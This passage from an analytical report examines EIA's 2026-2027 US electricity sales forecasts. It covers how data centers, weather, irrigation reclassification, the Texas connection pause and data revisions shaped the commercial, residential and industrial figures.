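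EIA's generation forecast also implies little growth in on-site power. Subtracting the electric power sector from total generation leaves about 150 billion kWh for industrial and commercial sites in each year from 2025 to 2027. Thomas expects data centers to have between 5 and 13 GW of on-site power running by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Over a full year, 5 GW running at half of capacity would generate 22 billion kWh, and 13 GW at two-thirds would generate 76 billion. Developers have already nearly reached 5 GW, according to Cleanview's November count. The forecast could still be right if EIA counts most of the new plants in the electric power sector, but its published totals do not show whether it does.

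Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid still served most US data center load in June 2026. They forecast that on-site power will supply well over half of new data centers from 2028. If they are right and most of that power counts as direct use, commercial sales will leave out more than half of the growth in AI's electricity demand.

Some of the electricity now left out will enter commercial sales later. Vantage plans to connect its Virginia site to the grid eventually, and other developers see their turbines as a temporary supply. When such a site switches to a utility, its load moves from direct use to commercial sales, so sales rise even though the servers use no more electricity. If the xAI sites switched, they could add 8.7 billion kWh a year to commercial sales, about a sixth of the growth EIA forecasts for 2026.

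## Residential sales and the effect of weather

EIA expects homes to buy 1,546 billion kWh of electricity in 2026, 11 billion kWh less than commercial customers. Its July forecast for homes was 1,508 billion kWh. Much of the increase came from an unusually hot summer, because weather affects electricity sales to homes far more than sales to businesses.

### Why residential sales vary more

An air conditioner has to remove more heat from a house on a 95°F day than on an 80°F day, and on a mild day it may not run at all. Similarly, electric heating has to supply more heat on colder winter days. Offices and shops also need heating and cooling, but their lights, ventilation and refrigerators run on much the same schedule all year.

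Data centers vary even less, because hot weather affects their cooling equipment but not their servers. Suppose a data center's servers draw a constant 80 megawatts, while its cooling draws 16 megawatts in April and 24 in July. Its total load rises from 96 to 104 megawatts, or 8%. By comparison, average daily sales to homes were 67% higher in July 2025 than in April. EIA recorded these monthly sales for 2025:

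| Billion kWh, 2025 (preliminary) | Residential | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| January | 152.3 | 124.4 |
| February | 127.5 | 113.2 |
| March | 109.0 | 114.4 |
| April | 97.3 | 112.4 |
| May | 104.9 | 119.9 |
| June | 135.8 | 130.6 |
| July | 168.0 | 144.4 |
| August | 155.2 | 142.3 |
| September | 126.8 | 129.8 |
| October | 107.3 | 124.7 |
| November | 101.2 | 114.8 |
| December | 129.7 | 122.5 |

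Residential sales peak twice a year, in January and July, while commercial sales have a clear peak only in summer. Commercial customers bought more electricity than residential customers in six months of 2025, all in spring or autumn.

Data centers explain only a small part of why commercial sales are steadier than residential sales. If data centers bought about 230 billion kWh at a constant rate in 2025, all other commercial customers bought 34% more electricity in July than in April. With data centers included, the increase is 28%.

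The monthly figures also give a rough measure of how much electricity use depends on the weather. The four mild months (April, May, October and November) and the four summer months (June to September) each total 122 days. In 2025, homes bought 175 billion kWh more in the summer months than in the mild ones, and commercial customers bought 75 billion more. In the remaining four months, which are the coldest, homes bought 111 billion kWh more than in an equal number of days in the mild months, while commercial customers bought only 7 billion more.

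If electricity use for cooling rises in proportion to cooling degree days, a year with 10% more of them adds about 18 billion kWh to residential sales and 8 billion kWh to commercial sales. A year with 10% more heating degree days adds about 11 billion kWh to residential sales and 1 billion kWh to commercial sales. These estimates are probably somewhat low because customers also use some heating and cooling in the mild months.

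### The residential forecast from January to November

EIA's forecast of residential sales in 2026 rose in February, fell until July and then rose again. The last column below shows how much commercial sales exceeded residential sales in each forecast.

| Edition of the STEO | Residential sales in 2026, billion kWh | Commercial lead, billion kWh |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,519 | 3 |
| February | 1,541 | −21 |
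| May | 1,524 | 3 |
| June | 1,512 | 35 |
| July | 1,508 | 42 |
| September | 1,527 | 15 |
| October | about 1,542 | about 6 |
| November | 1,546 | 11 |

The January figures are from DiSavino (2026), the May figures from Reuters (2026), and the July figures from a Chinese news report, 财联社's *EIA大幅下调油价预期，预计美国今明两年用电需求创新高* (2026). The October row is an estimate, based on the growth rates Enerdata gave for commercial and industrial sales in that edition. Subtracting commercial sales, industrial sales, transportation and direct use from total consumption leaves about 1,542 billion kWh for homes. Rounding could put this off by 2 or 3 billion kWh.

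Between January and February, EIA raised its forecast of heating degree days in 2026 from 3,915 to 4,084, or 4.3%, after a severe winter storm named Fern. By the rough measure above, that would add only about 5 billion kWh to residential sales, yet EIA raised its forecast of those sales by 22 billion kWh. The storm may also have affected the forecast in other ways, since many of EIA's equations carry high sales in one month into the next.

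The extra sales did not appear, and homes bought 4.7% (7.2 billion kWh) less electricity in January 2026 than in January 2025. Utilities may have billed some of the electricity used during the storm in February, but February sales rose by only 0.5 billion kWh. EIA later put first-quarter heating degree days 5% below their ten-year average.

Homes bought 722.6 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 0.6% less than a year earlier. The whole decline occurred in January, and sales from February to June were slightly higher than in the same months of 2025.

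All the growth in the November forecast must therefore come from the second half of the year. Subtracting the first-half figure from 1,546 billion kWh leaves 823 billion, which is 35 billion, or 4.5%, more than in the second half of 2025. The same subtraction with the July forecast leaves 785 billion, slightly less than in the second half of 2025.

Some of the 35 billion kWh may come from revised data rather than higher use. EIA raised its total for 2025 in November, and it may also have revised residential sales for the first half of 2026. But the October forecast came before that revision and already implied an increase of about 31 billion kWh in the second half, so most of the rise since July is a response to the summer or to other new information EIA had by the start of October.

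### The summer of 2026

The summer of 2026 was hotter than EIA had expected. In May, it forecast about 1,610 cooling degree days for the year, 4% more than in 2025. In November, it put the increase at 10.4%, which would be about 1,710 cooling degree days if its figure for 2025 has not changed since May.

Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026) quotes EIA as saying in September that "exceptionally hot weather" had increased electricity demand for air conditioning. Texas had some of the most persistent heat. EIA's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026) reports that load on the ERCOT grid averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week ending 22 August and 73.7 GW the next week. Those figures include data centers and factories, so they do not show how much of the load came from homes.

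The effect of weather is visible in national generation data. Headwaters Wire's *US natural gas generation sets summer record as renewables gain share* (2026) reports that gas plants generated 722 billion kWh in the four summer months, 30 billion more than in summer 2025. Renewable generation rose by 13% to 380 billion kWh. Some of this growth replaced coal, so demand rose by less than gas and renewable generation did. Still, EIA attributed the power sector's record generation partly to record-high temperatures.

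August gives the best indication of residential sales. EIA reported that total US generation that month was 6.8% higher than in August 2025. If total sales rose by the same percentage, they increased by about 27 billion kWh. If commercial sales grew by 5% and industrial sales by 1%, residential sales would have risen by about 19 billion kWh, or 12%.

That one month would account for more than half of the second-half increase in EIA's forecast. The estimate is approximate because billing periods do not match calendar months. August 2025 was also a low base for comparison, with residential sales 2.4% lower than in August 2024.

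Over the whole summer, a 10.4% increase in cooling degree days would add about 18 billion kWh to residential sales if electricity use for cooling rose in proportion. The rest of the 31 to 35 billion kWh could come from new homes, electric cars and air conditioners that use disproportionately more electricity on the hottest days.

Warm autumn weather, by contrast, lowers the forecast, but only by a few billion kWh, since most heating takes place between December and March. October had 14% fewer heating degree days than its ten-year average, and EIA expects the fourth quarter to have 8% fewer than average.

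### When commercial sales pass residential sales

Homes bought more electricity than commercial customers in every year from 2016 to 2025. Their lead was 177 billion kWh in the pandemic year of 2020 but fell to 42 billion in 2023, 32 billion in 2024 and 22 billion in the preliminary data for 2025. The previous low for the period was 26 billion, in 2017.

During 2026, EIA changed its forecast of when commercial sales would exceed residential sales. The January forecast put commercial sales 3 billion kWh ahead in 2026, but the February forecast put residential sales ahead again. In May, EIA described the sectors as about equal in 2026, at roughly 1,530 billion kWh each, and said commercial sales would lead "for the first time on record in 2027". The unrounded figures in that edition already had commercial sales 3 billion kWh ahead in 2026, but EIA evidently considered that margin too small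 to count. In June, after raising its commercial forecast and lowering its residential one, EIA moved the expected year to 2026. The November forecast still has commercial sales ahead in 2026.

Commercial sales already exceed residential sales over a twelve-month period, but this lead is very recent. In the preliminary data, residential sales were still 0.6 billion kWh higher in the twelve months to April 2026. Commercial sales were higher by 1.7 billion kWh in the twelve months to May and by 6.3 billion kWh in the twelve months to June.

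A cold December probably wouldn't bring residential sales back above commercial sales for 2026. In December 2025, homes bought about 25 billion kWh more than in 31 average days of the mild months, and commercial customers bought about 3 billion kWh more. If all of this extra electricity was for heating, the amount used for heating would have to increase by roughly half to eliminate a commercial lead of 11 billion kWh.

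Data revisions are a larger source of uncertainty. Compared with the preliminary figures, the final ones raised commercial sales relative to residential sales by 38 billion kWh for 2023 and 24 billion kWh for 2024. If the 2026 revision follows the same pattern, the commercial lead will grow. The lead could also disappear if sellers reclassified enough customers, because 13 data centers of 100 megawatts each use slightly more than 11 billion kWh a year.

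EIA's statement that commercial customers will overtake homes in electricity purchases is well supported. The order could be different for total use, which also includes the power data centers generate with their own turbines and the rooftop solar power homes use themselves.

### The margin after a normal summer

Commercial sales would have exceeded residential sales by more in a normal summer, because heat increases electricity use more in homes than in businesses. Each 1% increase in cooling degree days adds about 1.75 billion kWh to residential sales and 0.75 billion kWh to commercial sales, which narrows the gap by about 1 billion kWh.

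How much to subtract depends on how unusual the summer was. EIA's September forecast put the summer 5% above the ten-year average, but the growth rate in the November forecast implies that the full year will be about 11% above average, if the average EIA used in May still applies. The difference may be because September and October were hotter than EIA expected, or because EIA revised its weather data.

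| Billion kWh, 2026 | Residential | Commercial | Commercial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| November forecast | 1,546 | 1,557 | 11 |
| Normal summer, if 2026 was 5% above average | 1,537 | 1,553 | 16 |
| Normal summer, if 2026 was 11% above average | 1,526 | 1,548 | 22 |

The lead could have been larger. EIA's June and July forecasts, made before most of the hot weather, had commercial sales ahead of residential sales by 35 and 42 billion kWh. Degree days alone do not explain why the lead has shrunk so much since then, unless homes respond more strongly to extreme heat than this calculation assumes. A lead of about 20 billion kWh seems most likely for a normal summer, though 40 billion is possible.

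### Residential demand in 2027

EIA's forecast that residential demand will fall in 2027 depends on a milder summer. By the same rough method, 5.9% fewer cooling degree days than in 2026 would reduce residential sales by about 11 billion kWh. EIA also assumes 5.6% more heating degree days, which would add about 6 billion kWh. The net decrease of 5 or 6 billion kWh is smaller than the 8 billion or so implied by EIA's national total. New homes would normally add to demand, so weather probably has a larger effect in EIA's model than in this method.

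Residential sales would then be about 1,538 billion kWh in 2027. With commercial sales near 1,600 billion kWh, the commercial lead would grow from 11 billion kWh to about 60 billion. Another summer as hot as 2026's would reduce that lead by only 6 or 7 billion kWh. EIA's forecast for 2027 implies about 5% more cooling degree days than the ten-year average it used in May, so even the summer it calls milder would be warm by past standards.

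## Industrial sales and the peak of 2000

Industry is the only one of the three main sectors without a recent record for electricity purchases. EIA expects industrial sales of 1,061 billion kWh in 2026. In a January report for Reuters, DiSavino gave the record as 1,064 billion kWh in 2000, which matches the 1,064.2 billion in EIA's long series. The forecast is 3 billion kWh, or 0.3%, below that peak.

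If the November forecast is right, commercial sales will have grown by 34% since 2000 and residential sales by 30%. Industry's share of retail sales will have fallen from 31% to about 25%.

| Year | Industrial sales (billion kWh) | Compared with 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 946 | −11.2% |
| 2000 | 1,064 | |
| 2001 | 997 | −6.4% |
| 2003 | 1,012 | −4.9% |
| 2007 | 1,028 | −3.4% |
| 2009 | 917 | −13.8% |
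| 2014 | 998 | −6.3% |
| 2020 | 959 | −9.9% |
| 2024 | 1,035 | −2.8% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 1,042 | −2.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1,061 | −0.3% |

### Why sales fell and output did not

Industrial sales fell by 68 billion kWh in 2001. EIA's *Electric Sales and Revenue 2001* links lower industrial consumption that year to the economic slowdown. The economy soon recovered, but industrial electricity use stayed roughly flat until the next recession (Schwartz, Wei and colleagues, 2017, *Electricity end uses, energy efficiency, and distributed energy resources baseline*). In 2009 sales dropped by another 92 billion kWh, to below their 1990 level. They did not pass their 2007 level until 2024.

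Schwartz and colleagues found that industry shipped $3.97 worth of goods for each kWh of electricity it used in 1990 and $7.48 worth in 2014, adjusted for inflation. Industry's electricity use grew by only about 6% over that period, so its output roughly doubled.

Much of that growth came in the 1990s, before the peak in sales. Smart Grid Observer's *EIA Data Show the U.S. Manufacturing Sector Increasing Energy Efficiency and Production* (2021) summarizes a narrower comparison from EIA's surveys of manufacturers. Manufacturers used 26% less energy in 2018 than in 1998 but produced 12% more, so energy use per unit of output fell by about a third. Those figures cover all energy, including fuel that factories burn for heat. Industrial electricity sales fell by only 5% between the same two years, which suggests that factories cut their fuel use much faster than their electricity use.

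Better equipment is one reason output could grow without more electricity. Motors used half of manufacturers' electricity in 2010, and pumps accounted for 30% of the motors' share. An older pump often runs at full speed while a valve restricts the flow. Slowing the motor to 80% of full speed ideally cuts the power the pump needs to about half, because power varies with the cube of speed.

The other reason is a change in what industry makes. Suppose a smelter that produces $1 of metal per kWh closes, and an electronics plant with the same revenue opens, producing $20 of goods per kWh. Industrial output stays the same, but electricity use at the two sites falls by 95%, even though no machine has become more efficient. Schwartz and colleagues name both causes but don't estimate how much each contributed. EIA's *U.S. electricity consumption is rising again* (2025) similarly attributes the long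 period of flat national demand to efficiency and the shift from manufacturing to services.

Manufacturers' energy use has risen since a low in 2010, and EIA's 2022 survey found the third increase in a row, according to BIC Magazine's *U.S. manufacturing energy consumption has continued to increase since 2010 low*. Between 2018 and 2022, natural gas use rose by more than the use of all other energy sources combined, so this growth added relatively little to electricity sales.

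### Whether 2000 and 2026 are comparable

The industrial sector now includes some irrigation customers that it excluded in 2000. Until 2002, sellers reported them in an "Other" class, whose customers bought 109 billion kWh in 2000, by EIA's count. When the agency dropped that class in 2003, it moved irrigation to the industrial sector "where identified".

EIA did not make the same change to earlier industrial figures. For years before 2003, *State Energy Data System 2021* classifies all sales in the old "Other" class, except those to transit, as commercial. The 2000 industrial peak therefore excludes irrigation that the 2026 forecast includes.

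EIA gives no figure for the effect, but the sales data suggest about 20 billion kWh. Industrial sales fell by 6 billion kWh in 2002, rose by 22 billion in 2003, and rose by only 5 billion in 2004. Commercial sales fell by 6 billion kWh in 2003, although total sales grew. If commercial sales had instead grown by 1.2%, as in 2002, they would have been 20 billion kWh higher.

Spending on irrigation points to a similar amount. CoBank's *From the Ground Up* (2020) reports that farmers and ranchers spent nearly $1.9 billion in 2018 to run electric groundwater pumps. At 8 to 10 cents per kWh, that would buy 19 to 24 billion kWh. Some of those pumps may have been in another class before 2003, so 20 billion kWh is a rough estimate. Adding it to the 2000 figure raises the peak to about 1,084 billion kWh, which puts the 2026 forecast 2% below the peak.

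Sales also exclude electricity that factories generate for their own use. According to Schwartz and colleagues, this self-generation peaked at 156 billion kWh in 2000 and was down to 121 billion in 2014, when it made up 87% of all direct use. If industry has the same share of the 135 billion kWh of direct use implied for 2026, its self-generation is about 118 billion kWh.

| Billion kWh | 2000 | 2026 |
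|---|---|---|
| Industrial sales | 1,064 | 1,061 |
| Irrigation then outside the industrial sector | about 20 | already included |
| Industrial self-generation | 156 | about 118 |
| **Industrial electricity use** | **about 1,240** | **about 1,179** |

On this basis, industry will use about 5% less electricity in 2026 than in 2000. The difference may be smaller, because some of the decline in self-generation could come from changes in how EIA measured it. Total direct use fell by 18 billion kWh in 2005 and by 21 billion in 2007, but changed little in most other years. Such abrupt drops are hard to explain if factories were gradually retiring their generators. Even if self-generation had not fallen at all, industrial use in 2026 would be about 2% below the 2000 level.

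A paper mill that shuts down its own generator and buys the same amount of electricity from a utility raises industrial sales without using more power. A new sales record would therefore not mean that industry was using more electricity than ever.

### Forecasts above and below the record

EIA's forecasts for 2026 have been close enough to the 2000 figure that small changes moved them from one side of the record to the other:

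| Edition of the STEO | Industrial sales in 2026, billion kWh | Difference from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,082 | +17 |
| January 2026 | 1,069 | +5 |
| May 2026 | 1,053 | −11 |
| June 2026 | 1,066 | +2 |
| September 2026 | 1,059 | −5 |
| October 2026 | about 1,055 | about −9 |
| November 2026 | 1,061 | −3 |

The October figure is an estimate from the growth rates that Enerdata reported for that edition, 0.7% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2026.

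Between April 2025 and November 2026, EIA lowered its forecast of industrial sales in 2026, mostly because sales in 2025, the base year, were lower than it had expected. In April 2025, EIA forecast 2025 sales of 1,059 billion kWh, but its preliminary figure is 1,042 billion. That 17 billion kWh shortfall is about four-fifths of the reduction in the 2026 forecast.

The same thing happened between January and September 2026. EIA expected growth of 1.6% for the year in both editions, but by September it had lowered its estimate of 2025 sales by 10 billion kWh, from 1,052 billion. This moved the 2026 forecast from just above the record to just below it.

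A revision to 2025 sales may also explain why the industrial forecast rose in November. EIA added 21 billion kWh to total 2025 consumption that month, of which about 10 billion was commercial sales. If another 6 billion was industrial sales, the 1.2% growth rate in the October forecast would produce the November forecast exactly.

Without such a revision, industrial sales would have to grow faster in the second half of 2026 to reach the forecast of 1,061 billion kWh. Sales in the first half were 513 billion kWh, only 0.8% more than a year earlier. Sales from July to December would have to be 2.7% higher than the preliminary data show for the same months of 2025. Growth picked up after a weak January and February, but it averaged only 1.6% from March to June.

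Whether 2026 sets a record may depend on the final data. The forecast differs from the record by 3 billion kWh, and the 2023 revision lowered industrial sales by about 15 billion. The 2027 forecast is less ambiguous. Growth of 2.7%, the rate in the October edition, would raise sales to about 1,090 billion kWh, well above the published record but only slightly above the 1,084 billion figure that includes irrigation.

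### Oil, gas and manufacturing

EIA expects much of the growth in industrial sales to come from Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana, which make up the West South Central division. In the April 2025 forecast, industrial sales there rose from 250 billion kWh in 2024 to 282 billion in 2026, an increase of 13%, compared with 2% in the rest of the country. The four states accounted for 63% of the forecast national increase.

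In January 2026, EIA expected the division to provide more than 40% of industrial growth in 2026 and 70% in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Those shares come to about 7 billion and 25 billion kWh. EIA attributed the growth to oil and gas extraction, petroleum refining and liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas that export terminals cool to a liquid for shipping.

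All of these activities can use a lot of electricity. Oil producers need it for pumps, and gas producers for compressors. LNG terminals also have large compressors, but some drive them with gas turbines and others with electric motors, so two terminals with the same exports can add very different amounts to electricity sales. Many refineries and chemical plants generate some of their own power, so part of their growth may not appear in sales.

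In October, EIA forecast that LNG exports would grow from 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025 to 18 billion in 2026 and 19 billion in 2027. It expected crude oil output to rise over the same years from 13.7 million barrels a day to 13.9 million and then 14.3 million.

However, the link between this production and the electricity forecast is looser than EIA's explanation suggests. In February, EIA expected oil output to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. It has since raised that forecast by a million barrels a day, after disruption in the Middle East pushed up oil prices. Over roughly the same period, its forecast of industrial electricity growth in 2027 fell from 3.4% to 2.7%. Weaker demand from other industrial customers could explain this, but EIA has not published a breakdown by industry that would show whether it does.

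Estimates of who buys industrial electricity give some evidence that extraction is important. Schwartz and colleagues put manufacturing at 83% of industrial purchases in 2014 and mining, which includes oil and gas extraction, at 8%. EIA's *Electricity explained* puts manufacturing at 71% and mining at 13% for 2025. Applied to total industrial sales, these shares imply that mining's purchases rose from about 80 billion to 135 billion kWh while manufacturing's fell. But the shares come from different versions of EIA's long-term model, so some of the change may be due to differences between the versions.

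The evidence for new factories is weaker. EIA cited manufacturing in September but did not name any plants or industries or say how much electricity they would use. New factories may well be adding to sales, but the published figures do not separate them from existing factories that are producing more.

### Data centers in the industrial figures

EIA's forecasts suggest that it counts most planned Texas data centers in the commercial sector. In August, it expected total electricity sales in the West South Central division to grow by 64 billion kWh in 2027. After Texas paused new data center connections, EIA cut that forecast to 29 billion kWh in September. It still expected national industrial sales to grow by 2.6%, or about 27 billion kWh. If the entire cut of 35 billion kWh had come from industrial sales, EIA would have had to forecast national industrial growth of nearly 6% in August,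 far more than in any other recent edition.

Recorded sales are harder to separate by sector, because a utility that classifies customers by rate schedule may report a large data center as industrial. The problem seems greatest in the West South Central division, which had the largest revisions to 2023 sales in both sectors and has the fastest industrial growth.

Misclassifying one large data center could change whether industrial sales set a record in 2026. A data center with a constant load of 370 MW uses 3.2 billion kWh a year, which equals the difference between the forecast and the 2000 peak. If its utility reported that use as industrial, industrial sales could set a record without any increase in factory or oilfield demand.

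The effect on growth could be larger. Data centers probably add 30 to 45 billion kWh to commercial sales in 2026. If that is four-fifths of the growth in their electricity use, the other fifth is 8 to 11 billion kWh. Industrial sales are growing by only 13 to 19 billion kWh, depending on the base, so data centers could account for around half of that growth if sellers reported the entire fifth as industrial. The true amount is probably much smaller, because on-site turbines supply some of that fifth.

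## How the 2026 forecast changed, and how accurate such forecasts have been

In April 2025, EIA forecast that commercial customers would buy 1,492 billion kWh of electricity in 2026. The forecast rose to 1,559 billion by November 2025, fell to 1,520 billion by February 2026, and was back up to 1,557 billion in November 2026. It changed partly because EIA revised its growth expectations and partly because it received new data on past commercial sales.

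### The forecast by edition

| Edition of the STEO | 2025 sales, billion kWh | 2026 forecast, billion kWh | Growth in 2026, billion kWh | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,467 | 1,492 | 25 | 1.7% |
| Between June and October 2025 | about 1,474 | 1,540 | about 66 | 4.5% |
| November 2025 | 1,493 | 1,559 | 65 | 4.4% |
| December 2025 | 1,486 | 1,530 | 44 | 3.0% |
| January 2026 | 1,486 | 1,522 | 36 | 2.4% |
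| February 2026 | 1,486 | 1,520 | 34 | 2.3% |
| March 2026 | 1,493 | 1,525 | 32 | 2.1% |
| May 2026 | 1,493 | 1,527 | 33 | 2.2% |
| June 2026 | 1,493 | 1,547 | 54 | 3.6% |
| July 2026 | 1,493 | 1,550 | 57 | 3.8% |
| September 2026 | 1,493 | 1,542 | 49 | 3.2% |
| October 2026 | 1,493 | about 1,548 | about 55 | about 3.7% |
| November 2026 | 1,503 | 1,557 | 54 | 3.6% |

The American Public Power Association reported the forecast of 1,540 billion kWh without saying which month's edition it came from. It was almost certainly an edition between June and October 2025, because EIA first raised its growth rates to about the level in this forecast in June, and by November it had replaced the 2024 figure that the forecast started from. The October 2026 row is an estimate from the growth rates that Enerdata published. The June, September and October 2026 rows rest on the assumption that EIA used the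 same 2025 figure as in July.

### A higher base or faster growth

EIA raised its forecast of 2026 commercial electricity sales by 37 billion kWh between February and November 2026. It revised its figure for 2025 sales from 1,486 billion to 1,503 billion kWh, which accounts for 17 billion of the increase. The other 20 billion came from faster forecast growth, nearly all of it added in the June edition.

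EIA raised the 2025 base in March and again in November. In March, it added 7.8 billion kWh to commercial sales but left total sales at 4,058 billion, because it lowered industrial sales by 5.5 billion and residential sales by 2.3 billion. EIA had apparently undercounted sales in the South Atlantic division, which includes Virginia, and reductions elsewhere happened to offset the correction in the national total. It raised the South Atlantic's commercial sales by 5.3 billion kWh and total sales by 5.0 billion, and lowered total sales in the West South Central, Pacific and East North Central divisions. These regional changes don't fit well with the alternative explanation that EIA moved customers between sectors, although that would produce the same national pattern.

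The March increase was entirely in the first three quarters of 2025, so it corrected months that EIA had already recorded and did not reflect a strong end to the year. EIA also lowered its expected growth for 2026 that month, from 34 billion to 32 billion kWh. The 2026 forecast still rose by 6 billion kWh because the 2025 total was higher, and that rise could be mistaken for greater optimism about growth.

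The November revision was different because it also raised total consumption for 2025, by 21 billion kWh, including about 10 billion in commercial sales. The likely cause is the annual survey of electricity sellers, whose results arrive each autumn. A year earlier, the survey results had raised the 2024 commercial sales figure from 1,434 billion kWh in EIA's April 2025 edition to 1,451 billion.

The EIA raised its 2026 forecast by about 9 billion kWh between October and November 2026. An upward revision of about 10 billion kWh to the base from which it measures growth explains the entire increase, so expected growth was unchanged or very slightly lower.

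New data also explain the rise from 1,540 billion to 1,559 billion kWh in the autumn of 2025. The earlier forecast implies 2024 sales of about 1,431 billion kWh. Applying its growth rates, 3.0% and 4.5%, to the final 2024 figure gives:

1,451 billion kWh × 1.03 × 1.045 ≈ 1,562 billion kWh

That is slightly more than EIA forecast in November 2025. In both years, then, the forecast rose in autumn because EIA corrected past data, not because of new information about data centers still to be built.

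### The December 2025 cut

EIA made its largest cut to the 2026 forecast, 29 billion kWh, between the November and December 2025 editions. About 8 billion kWh of the cut came from a lower estimate of 2025 sales, and 21 billion came from slower forecast growth.

In November, EIA had expected commercial sales in the West South Central division to grow by 17% in 2026. Texas and the three other states in the division accounted for 61% of the commercial growth EIA forecast nationwide. EIA noted that its forecast for the region was consistent with ERCOT's projections.

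Four weeks later, EIA lowered its forecast of ERCOT's growth because of "how much large load electricity demand has come online so far this year". The change gave less weight to what ERCOT expected and more to what had happened. EIA now forecast that commercial sales in the four states would grow by about 7% in 2026.

The table shows how the forecast of 2026 commercial sales changed by region, in the December cut and afterward.

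| Commercial sales in 2026, billion kWh | November 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West South Central | 279 | 251 | 246 | 256 |
| South Atlantic | 368 | 366 | 367 | 375 |
| East North Central (Ohio to Wisconsin) | 202 | 202 | 195 | 200 |
| Mountain and Pacific coast | 290 | 289 | 297 | 297 |
| All other states | 420 | 422 | 423 | 423 |
| **United States** | **1,559** | **1,530** | **1,527** | **1,550** |

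The West South Central division accounts for 27 billion of the 29 billion kWh cut. The cut there grew from 1.8 billion kWh in the fourth quarter of 2025, equivalent to a constant load of 0.8 GW, to 8.0 billion kWh, or 3.6 GW, in the fourth quarter of 2026. If EIA had only removed the customers that were missing at the end of 2025, the gap would have stayed near 0.8 GW, so it must also have assumed that new customers would connect more slowly, or use less power, throughout 2026.

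EIA also cut its forecast of industrial sales in the four states by 19 billion kWh. If the missing large loads were mostly data centers and cryptocurrency mines, EIA had been counting about two-fifths of their expected electricity as industrial, a larger share than the cut to the 2027 forecast suggests. But factories and oilfields are also large loads, so some of the 19 billion kWh may have been unrelated to computing.

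Utility Dive reported the cut in terms of generation, for which EIA lowered its 2026 forecast from 4,382 billion to 4,327 billion kWh, and attributed it to ERCOT. That attribution is mostly right, because EIA cut its forecast for generation in ERCOT by 35 billion kWh, or 63% of the national reduction of 55 billion. Most of the remainder came from smaller cuts in the Northwest, the Midwest, PJM and the Southwest.

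Later data support the cut to the forecast for Texas and its neighbors. In November 2025, EIA expected their commercial sales to reach 125 billion kWh in the first half of 2026. In December it lowered this to 116 billion. By July, when it had recorded data for part of that period, EIA put the figure at 119 billion. The December forecast was therefore a little too low, but the November one was too high by more than twice as much.

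### The increase in mid-2026

EIA's forecast of growth for 2026 kept falling after December and was down to 33 billion kWh in May. It rose to 54 billion in June and 57 billion in July.

Three divisions account for almost all of the increase in the 2026 forecast between May and July: the West South Central (10 billion kWh), the South Atlantic (8 billion) and the East North Central (5 billion). EIA had already named Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Ohio, all in these divisions, as places where data centers were raising commercial sales.

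Hot weather is an unlikely cause of the increase in forecast commercial sales, because it would have raised residential sales too. Over the same two months, EIA cut its forecast of residential sales for July to September by 13 billion kWh, which suggests that it expected a milder summer than before. But it raised its forecast of commercial sales by 8 billion kWh for that quarter and by 7 billion kWh for the fourth quarter, when little cooling takes place.

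Recorded sales had also been stronger than EIA expected. In May, EIA forecast that growth in commercial sales would slow to 1.7% in the second quarter, but sales rose by about 4% from a year earlier. Sales for the first half of the year were up 3.3%.

By July the national forecast was only 8 billion kWh below that of November 2025. EIA had lowered its forecast for the West South Central region by 23 billion kWh and raised its forecast for the rest of the country by 14 billion. The November 2025 and November 2026 forecasts are therefore close partly by luck. In November 2025, EIA had expected too much growth in and around Texas and too little elsewhere, and it had started from a 2025 figure that was too low.

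### The Texas pause

The second large revision tied to data centers affects 2027 much more than 2026. In its September 2026 edition, EIA noted a pause on new data center connections in Texas and cut its forecast of 2027 sales in the West South Central division from 829 billion to 790 billion kWh. The figures below cover all customers, not only commercial ones.

| Edition | West South Central sales in 2026, billion kWh | Sales in 2027, billion kWh | Growth in 2027, billion kWh |
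|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 771 | 833 | 62 |
| March 2026 | 760 | 838 | 78 |
| May 2026 | 759 | 833 | 74 |
| July 2026 | 768 | 837 | 69 |
| August 2026 | 765 | 829 | 64 |
| September 2026 | 761 | 790 | 29 |

The forecast for 2027 had stayed between 829 billion and 838 billion kWh since January, so a one-month drop of 39 billion kWh, equal to a constant load of about 4.5 GW, was exceptional. The 2026 forecast fell by only 4 billion kWh. Sites that are already running keep operating during a pause on new connections, and a site that would have connected late in 2026 would have added little to that year's sales.

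Growth of 29 billion kWh in 2027 is still almost 4%. Some of it probably comes from data centers that connected before the pause and will run for a full year in 2027. Oil and gas sites, factories and homes also account for some.

The pause reduced expected national growth in both commercial and industrial sales. In July, EIA expected commercial sales to grow by 71 billion kWh in 2027 and industrial sales by 42 billion. The shares of growth it published in September imply about 43 billion for commercial sales and 27 billion for industrial sales. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction is in the commercial sector and the rest is in the industrial sector. Other changes between July and September may have contributed, but the forecast for total US sales in 2027 fell by about 48 billion kWh in that period, and the West South Central division accounts for 47 billion of that.

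EIA had not reversed its cut to forecast growth by November. In October, it expected commercial sales to grow by 2.8% in 2027, the same as in September but below the 4.6% it forecast in July. In November, it expected total US consumption to grow by 64 billion kWh in 2027, slightly less than the 68 billion it forecast in October.

EIA had already lowered its Texas forecast before the pause. In November 2025, it expected the four states to buy 824 billion kWh in 2026. By August 2026, it did not expect them to reach that level until 2027, and after the pause it no longer expected them to reach it by then. A one-year delay in data centers causes large errors in a forecast that covers only two years.

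### Errors in forecasts of 2025 sales

All the forecasts of 2025 commercial sales in the table below were too low, including those EIA made after the year ended. The errors are measured against the November 2026 figure of 1,503 billion kWh.

| Edition | Commercial sales in 2025, billion kWh | Error, billion kWh | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,467 | −36 | −2.4% |
| Between June and October 2025 | about 1,474 | about −29 | about −1.9% |
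| November 2025 | 1,493 | −10 | −0.6% |
| December 2025 | 1,486 | −17 | −1.2% |
| February 2026 | 1,486 | −17 | −1.2% |
| July 2026 | 1,493 | −10 | −0.6% |

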